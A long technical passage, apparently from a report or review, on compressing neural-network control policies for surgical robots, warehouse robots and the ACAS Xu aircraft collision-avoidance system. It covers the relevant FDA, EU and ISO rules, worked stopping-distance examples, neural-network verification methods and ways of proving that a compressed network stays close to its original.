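A mistake followed by a recovery counts as a success on a dead organ, but in a patient the mistake might already have caused an injury. In one recorded case, the clip applier moved to clip both tubes before the planner corrected it.

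Compressing a surgical robot's policy could weaken its ability to correct mistakes without much effect on its ordinary movements. Suppose each procedure needs six corrections, and quantization lowers the success rate of each from 99.5% to 98%. The chance that all six succeed falls from 97% to 89%. Engineers who compared the two versions only on demonstrations without mistakes would miss this drop.

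### What regulators ask of a surgical robot

Manufacturers usually organise their evidence around two international standards, one of which, ISO 14971, covers risk management. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, reduces the risks and weighs the remaining risk against the medical benefit. Safer design takes priority, followed by protective measures and then warnings. For a robot that might clip the wrong tube, requiring the surgeon to confirm each clip would therefore be better than a warning in the manual. The standard does not set an acceptable failure probability, so the manufacturer has to choose one and justify it.

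IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, from requirements to maintenance, and requires more evidence when a software failure could cause more serious harm. An engineer who replaces a model with a quantized version must analyse what the change could affect and repeat the relevant tests.

The FDA treats surgical robots as class II devices, which means moderate risk. Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues found, 44 took the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The other five took the De Novo route, which is for new types of device. Lee and colleagues warn that a series of 510(k) clearances for small changes can lead to a device far more complex than the first. They also mention speculation that the FDA might put level 4 and 5 robots in class III, which has the strictest review.

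In September 2026, the FDA issued a 50-page draft guidance for surgical robots (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). It sets out what the FDA wants to see on system stability, latency, instrument motion, software and clinical data, among other subjects. Compression can change latency and instrument motion, so a manufacturer would need to measure both on the compressed version. The FDA is still gathering views on greater autonomy and has scheduled a workshop for 2 and 3 December (FDA, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*, 2026).

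In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess a surgical robot before sale. The manufacturer must tell that body about substantial changes. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, including requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. AI that performs a safety function in a device generally counts as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment.

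An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment. Under the Act, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider planned it and included it in the original assessment. A manufacturer that expects to quantize its model later therefore has good reason to include quantization in that assessment.

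### Quantizing a model after FDA clearance

Moon Surgical's Maestro shows how the US rules would work. The robot's two motorised arms hold the camera and instruments during keyhole surgery. At the surgeon's command, a learned detector finds a chosen instrument in the video, and the camera follows it.

In its clearance letter of 27 June 2025, the FDA (2025) also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified changes later without a new submission. Such a plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA issued its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

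Maestro's plan covers two changes. Moon Surgical may retrain the detector on new data to recognise known instrument types more accurately, and may add cautery hooks as a new type. The updated detector must pass the same tests as the original. The public summary of the plan does not mention quantization.

Suppose the company now wants to replace the detector with an 8-bit version. It would work through these steps:

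1. Check whether the full plan covers the change. If it does, and the new version passes the tests in the plan, no new 510(k) is necessary.
2. If the plan does not cover it, decide whether the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If it could, submit a new 510(k) and wait for clearance.
3. If it could not, install the new version without a submission.

The FDA's quality rules require the company to review, approve and document the change in every case. If the company skips a required submission, the modified robot is adulterated and misbranded under the law.

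The decision in step 2 needs test results. Moon Surgical tested the original detector on videos that included unfamiliar brands of instrument. It required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to meet its specification, both for the accuracy of the detections and for the share of instruments found. Suppose the specification for that share is 90%, and the original detector finds 93% of instruments, with a lower end of 91%, while the 8-bit version finds 92%, with a lower end of 89.5%. The 8-bit version fails because its lower end is below 90%, even though the share it finds is only one percentage point smaller.

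A version that passed the detection tests could still behave differently in the closed loop. If it missed the instrument in many consecutive images rather than in scattered single ones, the camera might lose the instrument at a critical moment. The company would therefore need to repeat the camera movement and latency tests as well as the detection tests.

A manufacturer that expects to compress its model could propose the compression in its original plan, specifying the bit widths, the output tolerance η and the tests that each version must pass. Many devices have no plan, including the da Vinci SP, which the FDA (2025) cleared in December 2025. Its manufacturer would have to start at step 2.

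### Stopping a warehouse robot from outside the policy

In a warehouse, safety usually depends on equipment that works independently of the policy. A laser scanner measures the distance to objects around the robot. If something enters a set zone, called the protective field, a safety controller cuts the drive and applies the brakes. Other circuits limit the speed and respond to the emergency-stop buttons. The policy can choose a route and speed within these limits, but it cannot switch them off.

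ISO 3691-4 sets requirements for driverless trucks, including mobile robots that carry goods. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot arms and the cells they work in. ISO 13849 defines performance levels for the reliability of safety functions, from a to e, with e the strictest. The function that detects people in front of a driverless truck generally has to meet level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

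A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night accumulates 8.8 million hours a year. At the limit for level d, its stop functions would fail dangerously almost nine times a year. Each failure would injure someone only if a person were in the robot's path before the fault was detected. Engineers calculate the failure rate from component failure data and from how well the system detects its own faults, so they do not have to run robots for millions of hours to measure it.

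The rating covers the scanner, controller and brakes, but not bad decisions the policy makes while that hardware is working properly. The stop function therefore has to work whatever the policy does.

The protective field must be at least as long as the stopping distance

D = vt + v²/(2b) + m

where v is the speed, t is the time before the brakes act, b is the deceleration and m is a margin for measurement error. For a robot at 2 m/s with t = 0.2 s, b = 1.5 m/s² and m = 0.2 m, D is 0.4 + 1.33 + 0.2 = 1.93 m. A field of 2 metres is just long enough.

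If a badly quantized policy commanded 3 m/s, the stopping distance would be 3.8 metres, and the robot would hit a person standing at the edge of the field at about 2.2 m/s. A separate speed limit of 2 m/s prevents this. With both the field and the speed limit in place, the calculation holds for the reference policy, the compressed policy and random commands.

The calculation still depends on physical assumptions. If a heavy load reduces the deceleration to 1 m/s², the robot hits the person at 0.9 m/s even though the scanner and controller work perfectly. Engineers therefore have to use the braking performance with the heaviest load on the worst floor. The calculation also assumes the person stands still. If someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, it needs 4.4 metres to stop before they meet.

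Amazon uses learned models to coordinate large fleets of warehouse robots, a level above controlling each robot. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, presents models of this kind, trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots. One design predicts a robot's next moves from its surroundings, and another treats the whole fleet as an image. In July 2025, Amazon announced that it would use DeepFleet to route its robots and expected to improve their travel time by 10%.

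The paper evaluates predictions of movement, so its results are not evidence about collisions. But if a plan sends two robots to the same place, their own safety systems should still stop them. A planner error would then mainly cause delays, although these could affect hundreds of robots at once. An engineer could judge a compressed planner largely by travel times and blockages.

### Learned safety components under the EU Machinery Regulation

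Some developers want a network to perform the safety function itself, for example by recognising people in camera images. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has special rules for some of these components. It replaces a 2006 directive and becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023).

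For most machinery, the manufacturer can assess conformity itself, but a summary from the European Parliament lists six categories that require an independent assessment. One of them is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The regulation also requires that control systems keep self-evolving machinery within its defined task and space, and that people can correct the machinery at any time. For safety software in general, the machine must keep a record of the versions installed, which would show when a compressed network replaced the original.

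It is unclear whether a network whose weights are fixed after training counts as self-evolving. In ordinary language it does not, because its response to a given input stays the same. The testing company Intertek (2025) reads the term more broadly, arguing that the evolution happens during training and shows in the network's behaviour during operation. On that reading, most components based on machine learning would probably need independent assessment, including frozen policies trained by reinforcement learning. A shorter Intertek post, *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, says only that such systems "may still be considered" self-evolving.

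Intertek sells assessments, so it could benefit from a broad reading. But its argument has some merit, because a frozen network can miss a person for the same reasons as one that keeps learning. The official guide to the regulation may settle the matter. IBF Solutions reports that working groups are preparing it, and that one of them deals with safety functions that use AI. Until the guide is published, a manufacturer with a frozen network in a safety function should probably plan for an independent assessment.

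A policy that only chooses routes while a conventional scanner and controller protect people performs no safety function, so it does not need to be certified as one. If engineers replace the scanner with a learned detector, however, that network becomes part of the safety function, and any error that compression adds to it becomes an error in the safety function.

Anyone who substantially modifies a robot after sale takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The regulation defines a substantial modification as one that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require significant new protection. A warehouse operator that compresses a learned person detector on its own initiative could therefore become legally responsible for it.

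### What supervision and stopping leave to be proved

Suppose a surgical robot may injure a patient through a policy error in at most 0.1% of operations. Showing this with 90% confidence by testing the policy alone would take 2,302 operations without a dangerous error. If a surgeon catches at least 90% of dangerous errors in time, the policy may make such an error in up to 1% of operations. Showing that both rates hold takes 299 operations without a dangerous error, plus 29 staged errors that surgeons catch every time. Each test has 95% confidence, so together they support the 0.1% limit with 90% confidence, using 328 trials instead of 2,302.

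The saving depends on how closely the staged errors resemble real ones. Compression could replace slow, obvious errors with sudden ones that surgeons catch less often. The earlier result for the surgeons would then no longer apply, even if the compressed policy made no more errors than the reference.

Human reaction time also limits what supervision can achieve. If a surgeon takes 1.5 seconds to notice an error and stop the robot, an instrument moving at 20 millimetres per second travels 30 millimetres first. A separate speed limit of 2 millimetres per second reduces this to 3 millimetres, which may still be too far beside an artery. Surgeons may also react more slowly after hundreds of uneventful operations, which a short test is unlikely to reveal.

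A stop function reacts faster than a person, who may also lose concentration, but it responds only to what its sensors can detect. A scanner that measures distances near the floor may miss a raised fork or an object hanging from a shelf. The stop function also does not prevent the policy from loading a pallet so badly that it falls later.

Stopping must also leave people safer than continuing. For a warehouse robot on a level floor it usually does, although hard braking can tip a tall load, and a stationary robot can block an emergency exit. In surgery, whether stopping is safer depends on the step of the operation. Maestro locks its arms with brakes when it detects a fault, which is reasonable for a robot that holds a camera. But locked arms could tear tissue that a robot is gripping if the patient coughs, and letting go could be just as dangerous if the robot is pressing on a bleeding vessel.

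For each stage of such tasks, the developer has to define a safe response, such as holding still, releasing or slowly withdrawing. To choose the right one, the robot has to recognise the stage correctly. If a neural network does the recognising, the developer needs evidence about that network too, before and after compression.

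## Proving properties of the network and of the whole system

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property. It either proves that the property holds for every input in a stated range or returns an input that violates it. For small policies, this can now take seconds. But such a proof usually covers a single decision, so it does not rule out a crash after a series of individually reasonable decisions.

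The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A neural-network version had fewer near-collisions than the original lookup table in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Researchers later analysed networks from the same early prototype and found encounters in which the networks steer an aircraft into another's path.

### Writing a property as limits on inputs and outputs

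Suppose engineers limit the stopping vehicle's braking to 4 m/s² for comfort. They keep h₁ and replace the unit that speeds the vehicle up with one that cancels excess braking:

z = 1.27v − 0.634d + 0.634

h₁ = max(0, z)

h₂ = max(0, z − 2)

a = −2h₁ + 2h₂

The value z is positive when the vehicle is moving too fast for the distance left. Braking grows with z until z reaches 2, then stays at 4 m/s².

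The engineers require the vehicle to brake whenever it is 10 to 12 metres from the line and moving at 6 to 8 metres per second. Written as a property, this is:

if 10 ≤ d ≤ 12 and 6 ≤ v ≤ 8, then a < 0

The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input within these limits for which *a* ≥ 0. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

The same form works for a network that chooses between options. The ACAS Xu networks calculate a score for each of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One requirement is that the aircraft turns if another is straight ahead and approaching. The input limits describe the distance, angles and speeds in that situation, and the output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

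Requirements for camera images are harder to write this way, because nobody can list the pixel values that make up a pedestrian. For image networks, the property to be proved is therefore often only that small changes to a particular image do not change the network's answer.

### Interval propagation and case splitting

The simplest proof method, interval propagation, pushes the input ranges through the network one layer at a time. In the example, z is smallest at 6 m/s and 12 metres, where it is 0.646. It is largest at 8 m/s and 10 metres, where it is 4.454. The ranges are therefore:

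- h₁: 0.646 to 4.454
- h₂: 0 to 2.454
- a: −2 × 4.454 + 2 × 0 = −8.9 to −2 × 0.646 + 2 × 2.454 = 3.6

The last range contains the true acceleration but is too loose to prove the property, because it includes accelerating at 3.6 m/s². That figure combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which cannot occur together because one requires z to be 0.646 and the other requires 4.454. Interval propagation allows this combination because it ignores the dependence between the units.

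Splitting the problem into cases restores it. A ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, and once that choice is fixed for every unit, the network is an ordinary linear formula. In this range h₁ is always active, so only h₂ needs splitting:

- If z is at most 2, h₂ is zero and a = −2z, which lies between −4 and −1.29.
- If z is above 2, a = −2z + 2(z − 2) = −4.

The vehicle therefore always brakes, at between 1.29 and 4 m/s², which proves the property.

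Each further undecided unit can double the number of cases, so modern tools first try something cheaper. They enclose each undecided ReLU between straight lines. In the example, h₂ never rises above the line 0.644(z − 0.646), which joins the two ends of its graph. Putting this line in place of h₂ gives

a ≤ −2z + 1.289(z − 0.646) = −0.711z − 0.833

The right-hand side is at most −1.29 over the whole range, which also proves that the vehicle brakes, without any splitting. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true values can add up from layer to layer. If the result is too loose, the tool splits a unit or divides the input range, then draws tighter lines for each part. This is called branch and bound.

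### Reluplex and the worst case

Splitting every unit of a network with 300 ReLUs could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Better algorithms avoid most of these cases, but probably not for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method is guaranteed to find a counterexample, or rule one out, in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

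Verification is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂) is 1 when the statement "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" is false and 0 when it is true. A network can have one such unit for each statement in a long puzzle, an output that adds them up, and extra units that rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Its output can be zero only if some choice of true and false values makes every statement true. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore quickly solve all such puzzles, which are among the standard hard problems in computer science.

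Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, reduces the splitting in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time and splits a unit into cases only occasionally. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex proved several properties of prototype ACAS Xu networks with 300 units each, including that they always give "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

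### What verifiers manage now

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, includes a test of 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks. The original attempts to answer these queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. PyRAT, one of the three, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 queries.

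Results for larger networks are mixed. The table shows how many queries the most successful tool settled in each test, either by a proof or by a counterexample.

| Networks | Numbers in each network | Queries | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 178 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
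| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly 1-bit weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 36 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. The VGG-16 network is by far the largest, but some of its queries let only one pixel change. The traffic-sign networks are an extreme case of quantization, and no tool proved any property of them; all 36 settled queries ended in a counterexample. This may be due as much to the fragility of those networks as to the tools, but engineers should not assume that fewer bits make a proof easier.

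Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, in some cases because a valid counterexample was missing. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one incorrect answer, in a test with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties in a test on vision transformers, where the next best tool proved 123. The designers of that test had removed most of the false properties, so it may not reveal when a tool wrongly reports proofs. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers in other tests, which is a reason to treat its perfect score with caution.

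An applicant for certification would benefit from confirming a proof with a second, independently written tool. It would be better if each tool output a proof that a much simpler program could check, which Ladner and colleagues describe as a longer-term goal for the competition. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but the installed program rounds its numbers.

### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

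The early design of ACAS Xu used dynamic programming to calculate the cost of each advisory in each situation. A situation has seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Even after engineers had thinned out the table by a factor of 180, it covered 120 million situations and five advisories, so it had 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 gigabytes.

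*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) replaced this table with a network of about 600,000 parameters, which needs 2.4 megabytes. The network had to reproduce the costs as well as the best advisory, because the system averages costs over several possible positions when its sensors are uncertain.

Training a network to minimise ordinary squared error does not ensure that it chooses the best advisory. Suppose a left turn has a score of 10.0 and flying straight has a score of 10.2, where lower is better. A network that estimates these as 10.15 and 10.05 is off by only 0.15 on each, but it ranks flying straight first. Estimates of 9.85 and 10.35 have the same squared error and still rank the turn first.

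Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which adds a heavier penalty when the network overestimates the cost of the best advisory or underestimates the cost of any other. The extra factor is four times larger for the best advisory, to balance the four other advisories in each situation. The network reproduced the table's turn advisories 72–74% of the time with the ordinary loss and 90–94% with the asymmetric loss.

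The best advisory changed in 2.07% of the table's situations, or about 2.5 million. The researchers then simulated more than 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise and weighted each by its likelihood. A near-collision occurs when aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally after losing vertical separation.

| Result | Original table | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.546 | 1.272 |
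| Encounters with an alert | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Encounters with a reversed turn advisory | 0.74% | 0.69% |

The network was better on all three measures, even though it was trained on the table. This is probably because the table uses the nearest stored situation, so its advice changes in steps, while the network approximates the table smoothly. In one simulated encounter, the aircraft turned slightly earlier with the network and passed safely in front of the intruder. With the table, it turned later, reversed its turn and had a near-collision.

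The encounters Julian and colleagues used concentrated on near misses, so they called for more analysis of whether the network would also give fewer alerts in a broader sample. They acknowledged "significant certification concerns" about neural networks and hoped future work would address them.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Later work replaced the single large network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Katz and colleagues and the VNN-COMP entrants analysed these smaller networks. Each property they proved concerns a single advisory, such as a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls such properties sanity checks, because they do not guarantee safety over time.

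A network can satisfy a property while the system it controls remains unsafe. At 10 m/s and 12 metres from the line, the stopping vehicle's policy brakes at the full 4 m/s², so it satisfies a property that requires braking. But the vehicle needs 12.5 metres to stop, and it crosses the line at 2 m/s. The aircraft system issues a new advisory every second, so a sensible left turn could be followed by a sensible-looking right turn that brings the aircraft back into danger.

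Julian and Kochenderfer combine a verifier with a model of how the aircraft move. Their method, called reachability analysis, has four steps:

1. Divide all the situations into small cells and mark those in which an encounter can begin.
2. Use a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in each cell.
3. For each marked cell and possible advisory, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that this region touches.
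4. Repeat step 3 until a near-collision cell is marked or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

For the stopping vehicle, one cell might cover distances of 10 to 12 metres from the line and speeds of 6 to 8 m/s. The earlier proof shows that the vehicle's acceleration in this cell is between −4 and −1.29 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the vehicle must therefore be 9.2 to 11.4 metres from the line, moving at 5.6 to 7.9 m/s. This region is slightly too large because it includes a vehicle at 6 m/s braking at the full 4 m/s², which the policy never does in that cell. The method can therefore raise false alarms, but if it finds no near-collision, none is possible under the model's assumptions.

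The researchers tested the method on two simplified systems they modelled on the ACAS X family. VerticalCAS tells a pilot to climb or descend. Its nine networks reduced a 1.22-gigabyte table to 103 kilobytes. The analysis used 653,600 cells, and checking the advisories took 5.5 hours of processor time. It proved that the aircraft would avoid an intruder in level flight even if the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², but the proof failed at 6 ft/s².

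A three-second pilot delay made near-collisions possible in the model. The pilot would still be following an old instruction to climb when the network advised a descent, and the network would then reverse its advice again. Adding a rule that blocked a second reversal made the proof hold again. Testing properties of single advisories would probably have missed this problem, because it depends on the order of the advisories.

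HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, was much harder to analyse. Even with both speeds fixed, at 200 and 185 feet per second, the analysis needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. The method proved that the aircraft would stay at least 1,046 feet apart, but only if they followed their expected turn rates exactly. After the networks were retrained on a table that penalised alerts less, the proof held with deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but alerts became more frequent. The method could not prove safety when the speeds were equal, or when the measured position could be wrong by 5% of the distance.

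### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from every possible near-collision to see whether the system could have led the aircraft there. They analysed the 45 smaller networks rather than the single network from 2016, and they let the aircraft speeds vary over the system's full operating range.

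To make the search manageable, the researchers rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. This rounding leaves the weights unchanged, unlike the quantization engineers use to compress a network. Each grid point has only one advisory, which the researchers could find by running the network once. The method therefore works for a network of any size, without analyzing the network's internals.

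The first grid divided the near-collisions into 1.27 million groups. For each group and each possible advisory, the algorithm calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It kept only the positions at which the network would have given that advisory, then went back another second. If no earlier positions remained, the group was unreachable. If the search reached a position beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres), it had found a path from a normal start to a near-collision.

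A path found this way might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original, unrounded system. If the aircraft missed each other in the replay, they made the grid finer and searched again.

Their assumptions favoured the system:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The protected aircraft also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and at once.
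- The sensors are perfect.
- A near-collision counts only if it exists at one of the one-second checks.

A proof under these assumptions would provide little assurance about how the system handles a manoeuvring intruder or a slow pilot. A counterexample is more informative, because it is a case where the system fails even when everything else works perfectly.

The search usually found a real counterexample within a minute. In one, a slow aircraft starts turning as soon as a fast intruder comes into range but cannot get out of the way in time. A larger operating range might solve that problem. In a more worrying counterexample, the system turns the protected aircraft back into the path of an intruder catching up from behind, even though the aircraft was already moving away from that path.

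A third counterexample lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause. If they are right, the fault lies partly in how the engineers described the situation to the network, and different inputs might remove it.

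The researchers then looked for conditions under which they could prove safety. They proved that the version with rounded states has no near-collisions if the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, close to the top of its permitted range. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the search again found a real counterexample.

The proof does not apply to the networks without input rounding, because they can give a different advisory between grid points. Engineers relying on the proof would therefore have to install the rounding step too. Bak and Tran suggest that rounding could suit certification, since a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large table. Rounding usually makes the controller perform slightly worse.

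### Why the simulations looked better

The two results are compatible because an average can improve while some cases get worse. If every encounter in the 2016 simulations had carried equal weight, there would have been about 232 near-collisions with the table and about 191 with the network. The network could have prevented 60 of the table's near-collisions while causing 19 that the table would have avoided.

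Random simulation can also miss dangerous cases altogether. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions as their search. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. With the aircraft approaching each other's altitude, the average was 0.07, or about one near-collision in 21 million encounters, so most batches would have contained none.

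The simulated near-collisions mostly involved a slow protected aircraft and a fast intruder. In 150 million encounters at the same altitude, the protected aircraft was never flying faster than 452 feet per second in a near-collision, but the backward search found a near-collision in which it was flying at 882 feet per second.

These counterexamples do not show that compression caused the failures. Bak and Tran searched the networks but not the table, which may fail in some of the same encounters. Checking this would require running the same search on the table, or at least replaying the counterexamples with it. A failure in any compressed policy is a reason to reject that policy, but only testing the original can show whether it is any better.

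### ACAS Xu and closed-loop proofs since then

All of these results concern an early prototype. The ACAS Xu standard that RTCA and EUROCAE adopted in 2020 uses numeric tables, so the counterexamples do not show that aircraft following the standard are unsafe. A later hybrid design keeps part of the table as a backup for the networks.

More recent work has made some closed-loop proofs easier by putting a model of the machine inside the network. The verifier then receives one larger network whose input is the current state and whose output describes the next one. In one VNN-COMP test, this network also includes a safety certificate, a learned function that marks certain states as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state respects the safety limits and that a machine in a marked state will still be in one at the next step. If both hold and the model is accurate, a machine that starts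 in a marked state stays safe indefinitely. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 12 queries of this kind, with six proofs and six counterexamples, for machines with two to six state variables.

A similar test checks the stability of a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. The verifier has to show that a Lyapunov function, a quantity used to prove stability, decreases at every step. Two tools settled all 80 queries, and no other tool settled more than nine. A small network approximates the quadrotor's motion, so the proofs apply to a real aircraft only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

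Researchers have extended the idea to policies that use camera images. They took a policy that steers an aircraft along a taxiway and placed a second network in front of it to generate the images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Several tools settled all 60 queries about it. Each proof covers only images the second network can generate, so it may not hold for a wet taxiway or a dirty lens.

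The 2026 competition also introduced a query format that can refer to several networks at once. An engineer can use it to ask how far a compressed network's output can differ from the reference network's.

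## Comparing the compressed network with the original

A proof about a network depends on the network's weights, which compression changes. For example, the proof that the stopping vehicle brakes relies on z being at least 0.646 in the stated range, and that bound depends partly on the weight 0.634. After compression, an engineer can either prove the property again with the new weights or prove that the two networks are close enough for the old result to apply to the compressed one.

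### When the original proof carries over

Suppose the reference network's output must stay below a limit b, and a proof shows that it never exceeds b − m, where m is the margin. If the compressed network's output differs from the reference network's by at most η, it never exceeds b − m + η, which is below b whenever η is smaller than m.

The policy with the comfort limit had to brake whenever the vehicle was 10 to 12 metres from the line and moving at 6 to 8 metres per second. The proof showed that it brakes at 1.29 m/s² or more, so the margin is 1.29 m/s². Rounding the distance weight to 8 bits changes z by 0.004d, which is at most 0.048 because d is at most 12 metres. The acceleration changes by at most twice as much as z, so η is 0.096 m/s². This is smaller than the margin, so the vehicle still brakes.

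With 4 bits, the distance weight becomes 0.544 and η rises to about 2.2, which exceeds the margin. The old proof no longer covers the network, but the property still holds because the smaller weight makes the vehicle brake harder. Repeating the proof with the new weights gives braking of at least 3.4 m/s². A compressed policy that fails the comparison may therefore still be safe, but the engineer has to prove the property directly.

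Networks that choose the option with the lowest score need twice the margin, because compression can raise one score by η while lowering another by η. If a left turn scores 10.0 and flying straight scores 10.2, the compressed network is guaranteed to still choose the left turn only if η is below 0.1.

The same argument can extend a closed-loop proof to the compressed networks. For HorizontalCAS, the verifier found every advisory that the original networks could give in each cell. If all other advisories scored worse than the best one by more than 2η at every point in each cell, the compressed networks could give no new advisories, and the original proof would still hold.

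For a small network with a few properties, it is usually simpler to prove the properties again on the compressed network, since current verifiers may need only seconds. Comparing the two networks is more useful when the original proof took a lot of computation or there are many properties, because a single η is enough to carry over every property with a large enough margin. An applicant can also defend the smallest of those margins as an upper limit for the output tolerance that EASA requires.

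### Following the difference through one neuron

Calculating the range of each network's output and comparing the two ranges is a poor way to find η, even for a single neuron. For the distances and speeds above, z lies between 0.646 and 4.454 in the reference network and between 0.694 and 4.494 in the 8-bit one. From these ranges alone, the two values of z could differ by as much as 3.85.

That figure combines a fast vehicle in one network with a slow vehicle in the other, although both networks receive the same input. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by tracking the difference itself, as the earlier tools ReluDiff and NeuroDiff do. If a neuron multiplies an input x by the weight w, and its compressed counterpart multiplies x′ by w′, then

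wx − w′x′ = (w − w′)x + w′(x − x′)

The first term is the error from changing this weight, and the second is the error passed on from earlier layers. A neuron with several inputs adds up these terms, plus any change in its bias.

For z, the second term is zero because both networks receive the same distance and speed. Only the distance weight changed, so the difference is −0.004d, which lies between −0.048 and −0.040. The resulting limit of 0.048 on its size is about 80 times tighter than 3.85. The ReLU never increases the size of a difference, so h₁ also changes by at most 0.048.

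Suppose compression also changed the output weight on h₁ from −2 to −1.99. The first term would be at most 0.01 × 4.454 = 0.045, and the second at most 1.99 × 0.048 = 0.096. h₁'s contribution to the acceleration would therefore change by at most 0.14 m/s².

Integer hardware also rounds the values that pass between layers. If it rounded h₁ down to a multiple of 0.05, the difference in h₁ could grow by up to 0.05 and the difference in acceleration by up to about 0.1 m/s². In a deep network, the allowances for rounding accumulate, and the final bound can be much larger than any difference that actually occurs.

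Pruning creates another difficulty because a removed unit has no counterpart in the pruned network to compare with. Li and colleagues put the unit back there with its output fixed at zero. This does not change what the pruned network computes, and the difference at that unit is then its output in the reference network.

In the first stopping network, pruning removed h₂, the unit that makes the vehicle speed up. The outgoing weight of h₂ is 0.1, and its value is 12.05 when the vehicle is stationary 20 metres from the line, so the original and pruned networks' commands differ there by 1.2 m/s². With a tolerance of 0.5 m/s², the comparison fails and shows that the vehicle no longer sets off.

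A distilled student is harder to compare with its teacher because their units do not correspond. Li and colleagues leave distillation to future work. A general verifier can treat the two networks as one large network whose output is their difference, but it then loses the advantage of similar weights.

### SimCert's guarantee for a share of inputs

Li and colleagues' tool, SimCert, can guarantee that the tolerance holds for a stated share of inputs rather than for all of them. It tracks the difference between the two networks' outputs to get two linear functions of the input, one never above the difference and one never below it. It then computes an upper bound on the probability that either function leaves the tolerance.

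Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality for this step, which takes account only of the range of possible values. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes account of how widely the values usually vary:

P(Z − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3))

Here Z is the value of one of the linear functions, μ is its mean, σ² is its variance and M is its greatest distance from the mean. A smaller variance makes the right-hand side smaller. Li and colleagues expect small variances after compression because the two networks behave similarly.

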